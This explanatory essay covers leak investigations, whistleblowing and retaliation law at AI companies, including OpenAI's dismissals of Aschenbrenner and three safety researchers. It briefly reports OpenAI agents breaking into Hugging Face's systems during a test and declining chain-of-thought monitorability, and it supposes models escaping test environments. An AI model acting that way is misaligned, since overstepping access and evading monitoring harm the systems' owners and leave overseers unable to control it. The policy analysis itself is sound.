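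Investigators then check what the remaining people did around the time of the leak, such as downloading the memo or writing to a reporter. A careful leaker who photographs the screen with a personal phone leaves little for the company to find, while an innocent employee who printed the memo to read on the train leaves a suspicious record. Automated warnings can also flag far more innocent people than leakers, because leakers are rare. At a company of 5,000, a detection rule that wrongly flags 1% of innocent staff will flag about 50 of them and perhaps one leaker.

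The next step is an interview, often with a company lawyer. The lawyer represents the company, which can generally fire an at-will employee in the United States for refusing to answer. An employee who has forgotten sharing a file months ago may also appear to be hiding it.

A company investigating a leak can search everything a suspect has written on its systems. The investigation can then shift from who leaked the story to whether the suspect ever broke a rule, and a longtime employee may well have. Companies can punish improper access as well as disclosure. OpenAI, for instance, accused three safety researchers it dismissed in autumn 2026 of violating its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*).

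Finally, the company decides whether to dismiss the employee. If it does, it may tell other staff that the person leaked information without saying what the information was. The former employee may be unable to respond fully without revealing confidential information.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, and that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner had worked on superalignment, OpenAI's effort to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He gave his account of the dismissal two months later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

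By his account, the trouble began in 2023, when he wrote an internal memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some of the leadership, who mostly said it was helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members. The board pressed the leadership about security, the leadership was unhappy with him, and he received a formal warning. He says someone in human resources told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

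In 2024 a lawyer questioned Aschenbrenner about his views on AI progress, whether the government should be involved, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. The lawyer also asked what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive and most staff signed a letter supporting Altman. Aschenbrenner had not signed it. OpenAI searched his work files and found that he had shared a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures with three outside researchers.

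Aschenbrenner does not deny sharing the document. He says that OpenAI staff often asked outsiders for feedback on safety ideas, and that he removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing it. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought this was already public because OpenAI had announced a four-year plan for superalignment in 2023. OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming because he had not remembered who received the document. He answered that the document was more than six months old and had taken him a day to write.

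OpenAI told its staff that it had dismissed him for leaking. The company did not respond to a request for comment on the interview, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. In July 2024 OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure.

Most of the detail comes from Aschenbrenner, who has an obvious interest in the matter, but he also volunteers facts that help OpenAI, including that he was undiplomatic, that he forgot who had received the document, and that the company had no obligation to keep him. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because sharing the document could have been the immediate reason for his dismissal while the earlier warning determined how severe the punishment was. Aschenbrenner says he was told that he would have received only a warning for the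 document if he had not already had one for the memo. If so, taking the memo to the board contributed to his dismissal.

He left just before his first shares were due to vest. OpenAI still offered him equity worth close to a million dollars, and he says he turned it down because he did not want to sign an NDA.

### The security case for secrecy

Companies have reason to guard their models because they are expensive to train and dangerous if misused. A model's weights are a computer file, so a thief can copy them and the company cannot get the copy back. The thief can also remove safeguards that the company spent months building.

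Research methods can be even easier to steal. A method that took a team a year to discover may fit in a few paragraphs, so a competitor might need only one talkative employee to learn it. When thousands of people can read every project's documents, the company depends on all of them to be honest and careful, and on every account being secure. An intruder once got into a system where OpenAI employees discussed their latest technical advances, according to heise online's *Attackers were able to read internal chats at OpenAI*. The intruder did not reach the technology itself, and OpenAI assumed that a private individual was responsible, but some employees worried that China could get in the same way. Limiting each account's access would reduce what such an intruder could read.

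Background checks and firewalls may do little against an employee who already has legitimate access. In March 2024 a federal grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The indictment alleged that he moved confidential information about AI technology from Google's network to his personal account while secretly working with two companies based in China. Limits on how much one employee can open, combined with alarms for unusual copying, are aimed at this kind of theft.

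US prosecutors have brought other insider cases against technology workers. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees And A Saudi National Charged* describes an alleged plot to pass private information about Twitter users to Saudi officials. A grand jury also indicted three Silicon Valley engineers with ties to Iran over trade secrets from Google and a second technology company. Courthouse News's *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets* reports that at least one pleaded not guilty.

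In October 2026, US authorities accused Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer employed at OpenAI since July 2025, of installing an audio recording device in the company's San Francisco office. Staff had found the device on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room where people often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (US Department of Justice, 2026) summarises the criminal complaint, which says cameras elsewhere in the office had repeatedly shown Alfozan near the room, although he had no authority to enter it.

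OpenAI then put a camera in the conference room, and the FBI says it filmed the employee checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that he had used a workplace tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars, and that he left a bag containing his identification and a second recording device in another room. He was arrested on 9 October. OpenAI dismissed him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

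Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. A judge had ordered him held without bail as a flight risk. Prosecutors cited his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, as Al-Monitor reported in *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also said a member of the Saudi military had booked flights out of the United States for his wife and son after the arrest. His lawyer replied that the man was a relative by marriage and that the wife had left over a visa problem, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026). The complaint does not say what Alfozan supposedly wanted to do with the recordings.

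Even Aschenbrenner, who lost his job in a leak investigation, thought OpenAI's security was too weak. Security threats are serious enough to justify strict controls on weights and research methods, and probably some monitoring of the people who handle them. The same controls are harder to justify for a memo saying that a team skipped a safety test. A foreign laboratory could not train a better model with that memo, although it might learn something from the test's design or results.

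### Does a rule protect secrets or reputation?

A company can punish criticism under a rule meant to protect secrets. Google dismissed a worker at Nest, its smart-home business, for posting complaints about management on Facebook. The complaints would have been of little use to a competitor, but Google justified the dismissal with its data classification guidelines. The worker's side argued that the guidelines were too broad under California law, which requires confidentiality policies to let employees speak about working conditions. Google revised the guidelines in 2017, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals.

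One way to test a confidentiality rule is to ask what a competitor or foreign spy could do with the information, and whether the company's reaction to its disclosure fits that danger. A company that is protecting a secret should object less when an employee removes the technical details, when the information is already public, or when the recipient is a director entitled to see it. If it objects just as strongly in those cases, it is probably protecting its reputation or its managers. It also helps to check whether the company punishes flattering leaks, since favorable coverage can reveal a launch date just as critical coverage can.

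The two complaints against Aschenbrenner lead to different conclusions. Sending a security memo to the board revealed nothing to a competitor, and directors can hardly oversee security if staff may not tell them that it is bad. If his account is right, the warning he received for sending the memo protected the leadership from an awkward question. He had already raised his concerns with managers, which a company might want staff to do before going to the board.

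OpenAI has a better argument about the document Aschenbrenner sent outside the company. The date by which a company privately expects AGI could interest a competitor or an investor, even if its executives say similar things in public, because it shows what the company is actually planning for. A company also can't let every employee decide alone what is safe to share. But Aschenbrenner had removed the detail he considered sensitive, and he says colleagues shared such ideas all the time. The best evidence of OpenAI's motive would be how it treated those colleagues. If it ignored similar documents from people who had not annoyed the leadership, secrecy was probably not the main reason it dismissed him.

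Outsiders can't classify Meta's dismissals because the company never said what the 20 people leaked. The memo that preceded the dismissals followed press reports about internal meetings and future product plans. A competitor could use the product plans, so dismissing someone for leaking them would easily pass the test, but much of what leaks from a staff meeting is only embarrassing. Meta's rule treats both kinds of leak alike. It applies "no matter the intent", so it makes no exception for an employee who tells a journalist about a danger.

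Ending the employee vote on questions at company meetings does not protect product plans, because Zuckerberg could always decline to discuss them. It does make him less likely to have to answer the question most employees want to ask, and to see his answer in the news the next day. He could reasonably reply that nobody can speak frankly to staff when every remark leaks, but that is an argument for keeping internal conversations private, and most of what is said in them would be of little use to a spy.

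## What separates whistleblowing from leaking

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026 and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. A congressman said the company appeared to be firing whistleblowers. Both could be right, because a leak can also be whistleblowing, depending mostly on what the person revealed and to whom.

### Near and Miceli's definition

*Organizational Dissidence* (1985), by the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, gives the standard definition of whistleblowing: the disclosure, by current or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to "persons or organizations that may be able to effect action". A practice is illegitimate if the organisation has no proper authority to carry it out, whether or not a law forbids it.

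This definition does not depend on motive. An engineer who reports a hidden test result out of spite towards a manager is still a whistleblower. The engineer also does not have to go outside the company, since a director or senior manager may be able to act.

The definition supplies two tests of a disclosure, and arguments about when whistleblowing is justified supply two more:

1. What did the person disclose? It should be wrongdoing or a serious danger, and not just something the company would prefer to keep quiet.
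2. Who received it? The recipient should be able to do something about the problem.
3. Did the person try other routes first, such as a manager, a safety committee or the board?
4. Did the person reasonably believe in the wrongdoing or danger? Someone can pass this test and turn out to be mistaken.

The philosopher Richard De George argued in the early 1980s that employees should disclose a serious danger publicly only after they have told their superior and exhausted the company's internal procedures. This makes sense if the company would fix the problem once it knew, but much less sense if the managers who would receive the report ordered the practice, or if the company plans to release the model within days. A fairer requirement is that employees first try whatever routes have a realistic chance of working in time.

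Someone who skips those routes, or who believes there is a danger based on poor evidence, can still be a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition, though perhaps an impatient or careless one. But someone who reveals nothing wrong or dangerous, or who tells only people who can't act on the information, is not a whistleblower.

### Dangers that break no law

Nearly everyone would call an accountant who reports forged invoices a whistleblower, partly because forgery is a crime and plainly wrong. But AI company staff often worry about things that are legal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an example from a letter to OpenAI by members of Congress. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied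 that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

Weak monitoring of an internal test may not have broken any law. The employees' warning still fits Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing, because the definition covers immoral or illegitimate practices as well as illegal ones, and the executives had the power to change the practice. The warning stayed inside the company, so it was not a leak, but whoever later told a newspaper about it probably did leak.

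Including legal practices is difficult because people disagree much more about what is immoral than about what is illegal. One example is the monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. People can read this text for signs that the model is planning something it shouldn't, but only while the text reflects what the model is actually doing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in September that he wanted to prevent a race into models that nobody can monitor. Two days later, OpenAI released Astra, which it describes in its own documentation as harder to monitor. Koch (2026) pointed this out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

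An OpenAI employee might consider that release reckless. The company could answer that it weighed the loss of monitoring against other benefits and told the public about it. Both positions are sincere, and the definition does not settle which is right.

Published commitments can settle some of these disputes. If a company promised to run a test before each release and skips it, an employee can cite the broken promise as evidence of wrongdoing, even if people disagree about AI risk. But if broken promises were the only evidence that counted, employees of companies that promised nothing would have the weakest claim to be whistleblowers, so a lack of commitments cannot be a defence.

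AI staff also often want to report harms that will probably never happen. Suppose a researcher thinks that an unreleased model has a 5% chance of helping someone make a weapon that kills thousands of people. That risk is far too high to keep quiet about. The standard for reporting it should be that a competent colleague with the same evidence could reasonably arrive at an estimate near 5%. The researcher should not have to believe that the harm is more likely than not.

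The phrase "under the control of their employers" also fits AI agents awkwardly. OpenAI did not tell its agents to take over the German wiki, but it controlled how closely it watched them and whether it told anyone afterwards. An employee who reported the incident would be blowing the whistle mainly on those decisions.

If disclosing a serious danger can count as whistleblowing even when nothing illegal has happened, the term could become too broad. Many people at frontier AI companies believe the whole industry is dangerous, and any of them could describe almost any leak as a warning. The disclosure therefore has to concern a specific problem, such as a skipped test or a hidden incident, that the recipient does not already know about and that someone can still act on. Leaking a launch date would not qualify, even if the person who leaked it is worried about AI.

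### Jacob Coxon's public warning

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that more than 100 million people saw. The warning was a leak only if it contained confidential facts rather than just a judgement, regardless of the size of its audience.

A departing researcher who writes that a company is building something it cannot control is expressing a judgement. That judgement may rest on confidential experience, and readers will take it more seriously because the writer was an insider, but a competitor learns nothing usable from it. If the researcher adds that an unreleased model got out of its test environment three times in August, the statement also contains non-public facts, and publishing it without permission is a leak.

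A general judgement is also less clearly whistleblowing, because Near and Miceli's definition requires the disclosure of a practice. An employee who says "I told the leadership about this flaw and they released the model anyway" discloses one, while an employee who says "AI could kill everyone" does not. A resignation statement can therefore be a valuable warning without being a leak or whistleblowing, and Coxon's was such a warning if it offered only an opinion about where AI is heading.

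It is also unclear whether the public passes the recipient test, because a hundred million readers cannot halt a training run, although they can put pressure on people who can. Congress passes more easily, because legislators can demand documents and write laws. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) came with a video about testimony by an "anthropic whistleblower". The video's label does not name the witness, so it does not establish that Coxon testified. It also does not show whether the witness was a whistleblower in the stricter sense, since journalists often use the word for any insider who criticises an employer.

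### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published on 8 October 2026, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe the safety work they did at OpenAI. Korbak studied how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought, and had been looking for the cause of the decline in Astra and similar models. Balesni, a founding member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment and was working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable. Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. She co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

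Korbak's and Balesni's jobs required them to talk to outsiders. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. METR published a detailed report in late August.

Before the dismissals, OpenAI's critics were complaining that it had told METR too little. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood Research six days of access. In a September letter published by his office, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, objected that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for releasing the information publicly. He added that the investigators themselves could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

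On 1 September The Information published an article about a secret technique behind Astra and the concerns it raised. According to the three researchers, the article was about supposed new model architectures that would be harder to monitor. Companies closely guard a model's architecture, which is its basic design. OpenAI dismissed the researchers around the end of September, and The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October.

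In its statement that day, OpenAI accused the three of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and of breaking the trust that its work required. It did not say what the information was. Nolan cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's computer infrastructure. She added that it was unclear whether the information was related to the recent incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

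Casar responded the same day, writing "This looks like they're firing whistleblowers" and asking what OpenAI was hiding. Common Dreams used his words in the headline of *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), which also quoted a campaigner who said chief executive Sam Altman had allegedly fired "the very people hired to keep us safe". Neither Casar nor the campaigner could have known much about what the researchers had shared, because OpenAI had not disclosed it and the researchers had not yet spoken.

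Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that he had no firm opinion on OpenAI's dismissal of the three employees because he did not know what they had shared or with whom. He knew of no law that protected disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. But he said this did not necessarily make the dismissals right.

### What the researchers say happened

The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety. Each also posted a short account on social media. These accounts describe three quite different events, although OpenAI's public statements treat the researchers as a group.

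Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), he was called to a meeting with the head of safety, who said the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. He added in the letter that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the work, and that he made every effort to follow them as they stood.

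Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", as Koch reported. He had been trying to broker an agreement between companies, which would have been difficult without talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he coordinated this work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

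Wang's account involves no outsider. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. The executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, with nothing to distinguish them. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

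In the letter, the three also deny being the source for The Information's article and say they do not know who was. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their attempt to get companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs. They say they had heard allegations about a shared board-level memo, but that OpenAI never raised these with them. They also deny telling the press about their dismissals.

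They ended by asking OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to avoid developments that make frontier models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. The last request relates directly to their main defence. They say they followed the norms of the time, and that OpenAI dismissed them for conduct it had considered normal a month earlier. Leopold Aschenbrenner defended himself in much the same way after his dismissal in 2024.

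OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct that included a number of violations. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

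OpenAI's reply and Korbak's account conflict less than they seem to. Korbak says the problem was how he communicated with METR, which could mean the channel he used or the details he included, rather than the fact that he raised safety concerns. OpenAI could then honestly say that it had not dismissed him for speaking out. The two accounts conflict more directly on whether OpenAI's policies were "clear", because the letter describes rules that OpenAI was still writing during the investigation. OpenAI could largely settle this by showing the written policy and its date, which need not reveal any technical secret.

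The researchers' accounts have gaps as well. They said they did not believe they had gone outside "the mandates of our jobs," but they could still have passed on non-public information that they thought they were allowed to share. By the end of October, however, Constantin was reporting a broader denial that they had ever shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

### The Signal chats and the questions from Congress

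More details emerged later in October. OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding that they had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to chat with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The three denied wrongdoing.

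The same article wrongly places the dismissals after the arrest of the Saudi engineer accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room. The arrest came on 9 October, eight days after the first report of the dismissals. The published accounts don't connect the researchers to that case.

The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people whose work involves computer security would also want them. Suppose that nine in ten leakers use the setting and so do six in ten innocent safety researchers. Finding it would then multiply the odds that someone is a leaker by only 1.5. If OpenAI required staff to keep records of their work conversations, using the setting could have broken that rule whatever the messages contained, but that would be a different and less serious kind of misconduct than giving away a model's design. Deleting messages also hurts the researchers, who may no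 longer be able to show that a conversation was harmless.

On 23 October, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) described the three as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. OpenAI's leadership may have found them inconvenient for this reason, but that does not show that the company acted on it. People who argue for more openness may also be more likely to share too much.

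On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, including Casar, sent Altman the letter that recounted the earlier warnings about monitoring. It contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The lawmakers called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what they had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

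The lawmakers also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. That promise would not settle which disclosures by OpenAI's staff count as whistleblowing. A document about a dangerous model can contain both a safety warning and the model's design, and giving it to a regulator is very different from posting it online.

Four weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI had still not said what information the researchers mishandled, which policies they broke, or which of the three did what. Published reports disagree about whether the information concerned infrastructure (Bloomberg) or model designs (Free Press Journal). OpenAI has a fair reason not to publish a secret to prove that someone leaked it. But it could describe the type of information and the type of recipient without revealing the secret, and it could give each researcher a written explanation.

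### Were the three whistleblowers?

Casar's description of the researchers differs from the defence in their letter. They said they had done their jobs in the way OpenAI then allowed, not that they had broken a rule to expose a danger. If that is true, Korbak's and Balesni's conversations with outsiders were not leaks and were mostly not whistleblowing, because sharing information with an invited investigator is ordinary work. Their dismissals could still be unjust, just as it would be unjust to fire a press officer for talking to the press.

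Casar's description of the researchers as whistleblowers would fit better if OpenAI's suspicions were partly right. Suppose one of them gave Greenblatt details of an unmonitorable design without permission, because OpenAI was about to build it and no one outside knew. This is the suspicion that makes them look worst as employees, but such a leak would plausibly disclose a serious danger. They deny it, though, so they should not be credited with bravery for it.

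The content test works only when the content is known. A design that hides a model's reasoning is a legitimate safety concern, while a diagram of OpenAI's data centres would usually be just a secret. The same information could also be both, since explaining why a model is hard to monitor may require describing how it works.

METR and Redwood were better placed than most outsiders to judge a warning, and they could advise OpenAI and publish their findings, so they probably met Near and Miceli's modest requirement that the recipient "may be able" to bring about action. But OpenAI had invited them to study one incident in July, and that invitation did not obviously cover the design of a future model. A conversation on a researcher's personal phone might not be part of the official investigation either.

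As for other routes, Balesni says he was already working with board members and executives on monitorability. If so, he was hardly going behind the leadership's back on the general subject, though that wouldn't show he had raised any particular disclosure with them. Korbak describes doing an assigned job, so he had no complaint to take to a manager first.

The researchers' case is strongest on reasonable belief. Before joining OpenAI, they had started a cross-industry position paper on the value and fragility of chain-of-thought monitoring, and Pachocki has publicly agreed that monitoring is getting harder. Even someone who thinks the three were reckless with information should accept that they were worried about a real problem. But OpenAI says the case was about whether they followed the rules, and they could have broken the rules even if their worry was sincere and well founded.

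By her own account, Wang neither leaked nor blew the whistle, so her case differs from the other two. She says she opened an email by accident and reported it, which disclosed nothing to anyone outside OpenAI. If OpenAI would not normally dismiss someone for that mistake, then either her account leaves something out or the email was not the real reason for her dismissal.

### One memo sent to three recipients

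The recipient's importance is easier to see if everything else stays the same. Suppose an engineer has a two-page internal memo. According to the first page, the company plans to train a powerful model whose reasoning nobody will be able to read, and managers have cancelled the test of whether it deceives its users. The second page explains the model's design. No law clearly forbids the plan, but the engineer reasonably believes it is dangerous and has told two managers so. They said the schedule would not change.

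If the engineer sends the memo to a regulator, the disclosure is still a leak, but it is also a strong case of whistleblowing. The design stays reasonably secure if the agency handles it properly, and California law generally protects reports to the government. The main weakness is that the plan may be legal, in which case the engineer may reasonably believe that it is dangerous but not that it breaks the law.

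The engineer might instead send the memo to an outside evaluator under contract to the company. If the contract covers the new model and the engineer's job includes sending the evaluator such documents, this is not a leak. It may not be whistleblowing either, since the company has asked for this scrutiny. But if the managers had told staff to hide the cancelled test from the evaluator, sending the memo would expose that concealment, and the engineer would be a whistleblower even if the contract entitled the evaluator to see the memo.

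The contract might instead cover only an earlier incident. The engineer would then be leaking, even though the evaluator would be the same organisation with the same duty to keep secrets. Korbak may have been in a similar position, depending on what he shared. An employee can cross this boundary without noticing, particularly when the company is still writing its procedures. It would help if somebody at the company could authorise disclosures quickly and in writing, so that nobody had to guess afterwards whether permission existed.

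The contract makes a big practical difference but probably a small legal one. Bullock's view is that the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. That is easy to defend if any group can call itself one, because a rival could set one up to collect secrets. The objection is weaker for an evaluator that the company has already vetted and bound to confidentiality. Even then, the company might have good reason to show the evaluator some systems and not others. If employees could override every such limit, companies might invite fewer evaluators.

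Koch and his colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that OpenAI publicly promised to share information with evaluators, then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. This is a good criticism if the researchers shared what the promise covered. It is less convincing as a general defence, because a company that agrees to give an evaluator access has not agreed to let each employee decide what the evaluator sees.

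Finally, the engineer could send the memo to a reporter. Publication might embarrass the company into restoring the test, but it could also reveal the design to every competitor, including some that care less about safety. The three researchers made a related point when they said The Information's article had undermined their work on limiting such designs. Even an accurate report about a danger can make private cooperation between companies harder.

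The engineer could reduce the harm by giving the reporter only the first page, which contains the warning. The public does not need the design to understand that managers cancelled a test. Sending only that page would still be a leak, and the employee protections Bullock described would not generally cover it, but it would be much easier to justify as whistleblowing than sending both pages. The engineer should also have stronger reasons to go to a reporter than to a regulator, because nobody can recall a published document if the warning turns out to be mistaken.

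## Retaliation and the laws against it

A whistleblower who is dismissed may have no legal claim. The law protects only certain reports made to certain people, and the employee must also show that the dismissal was connected to the report.

### Who must prove what

A retaliation claim requires a protected disclosure, a harm, and a causal link between them. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to punish the person for making it. Dismissal is an obvious harm, but a demotion or a threat can also count. The causal link is usually the hardest element to prove because it concerns the employer's motive, and most of the evidence is in the employer's files.

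US courts have used two tests to decide whether an employer retaliated against an employee for making a report. Under the older test, from a 1973 discrimination case, the employee makes a plausible case, the employer offers a legitimate reason for its action, and the employee must then prove that this reason is a pretext. Under the newer test, the employee need only show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

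The choice of test can decide a case, as California's Supreme Court explained in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (Kruger, 2022). Wallen Lawson, who looked after a paint manufacturer's products in hardware stores, said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour so that the stores would have to discount it and could not return it. He complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. He was also missing his sales targets, and the company dismissed him for poor performance. A federal trial court rejected his claim because he could not show that this reason was a pretext. California's Supreme Court ruled that the newer test applies to the state's main whistleblower statute, so employees can win even if the employer also had a genuine reason to dismiss them.

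OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 after he shared a document with outsiders. He says he was told that this would have earned him only a warning if he had not already received one over his security memo. He would struggle to argue that the document was a pretext, since he admits sharing it. Under the newer test, he could argue that the memo contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. But he would first have to show that the memo was a protected disclosure, and a complaint about weak security may not allege any breach of law.

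### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led the team that writes the rules for using its products. She had told colleagues she opposed ChatGPT's planned "adult mode", which would allow sexually explicit conversations. She also thought OpenAI's safeguards against child exploitation content were too weak and that it was not doing enough to keep adult material away from teenagers, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*.

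OpenAI said it had dismissed Beiermeister for sexually discriminating against a male employee, and denied that the concerns she had raised at the company played any part. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false".

It isn't clear that she made a protected disclosure. Saying that adult mode is a bad idea is not reporting a crime. Her concern about child exploitation content is a stronger basis for protection because US law bans such material, but California's main whistleblower statute would protect her only if she reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking the law and told someone with authority over her or over the problem. The published accounts say only that she told colleagues.

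The causal link is even harder to establish. Sayidali and colleagues stress that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections, and add that almost no one could prove it was retaliation. The timing is some evidence, but raising objections is part of the job for an executive in charge of product rules. If she raised one serious objection a month, any dismissal would have come within weeks of one.

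Better evidence would include the date of the discrimination complaint, whether the people who decided to dismiss Beiermeister knew about her objections, and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints against other managers. If the complaint came before her objections and a careful investigation upheld it, she would probably lose. If someone went looking for a complaint after she objected to adult mode, she would have a strong case on this point. OpenAI has a fair reason not to publish these details, since the male employee is entitled to some privacy. Beiermeister could demand them in a lawsuit, but that takes money and time.

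Landymore hints that the accusation was really based on a mentoring programme for women that she had started in 2025, but nothing in the reporting establishes this.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers that autumn, which led to a similar dispute over its motive, as Huo (2026) reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

The timing is more suggestive in a pending lawsuit against xAI. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, says he repeatedly told his supervisors that the company was neglecting safety while developing its chatbot, Grok, and that it dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to leadership. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that he sued in a California state court. His warnings included the risk that Grok would spread information tied to weapons,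 according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026). These are Kim's allegations, and he would still need to show that the law protected his reports.

### California's two statutes

California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees of all kinds of companies, and a receptionist at OpenAI has the same rights under it as a safety researcher. It covers an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that information they disclose reveals a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule, even if the employee is wrong about the law (*CA Labor Code § 1102.5*, Justia, 2024).

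The recipient must be a government or law enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Testimony to a public body holding an inquiry also counts. The statute also forbids retaliation against someone the employer believes "may disclose" information, which could help an engineer whom a company fires the day before a meeting with investigators.

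A company that breaks the statute can owe the employee a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, on top of damages. The penalty is too small to deter a frontier AI company, so any deterrent has to come from the damages and the publicity. The legislature last amended the section in 2023, before the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements (Counsel Stack, *Cal. Labor Code*, 2026).

The section doesn't protect AI staff who warn about something dangerous but legal. It also doesn't apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets, and an AI company could try to describe almost any internal test report as a trade secret. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses the trade secret problem by arguing that a company's testing method might be a trade secret, but the finding that a model is dangerous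 may well not be. An employee could then report the finding and leave out the method.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, deals with the first weakness for a small group of people. The law applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for bioweapons risk clearly qualifies, but a product designer who hears about the test from a colleague does not. Independent contractors are also excluded, although LawAI notes that an earlier draft covered them.

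These employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" even if nobody has broken a law, but the danger must come from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

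- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
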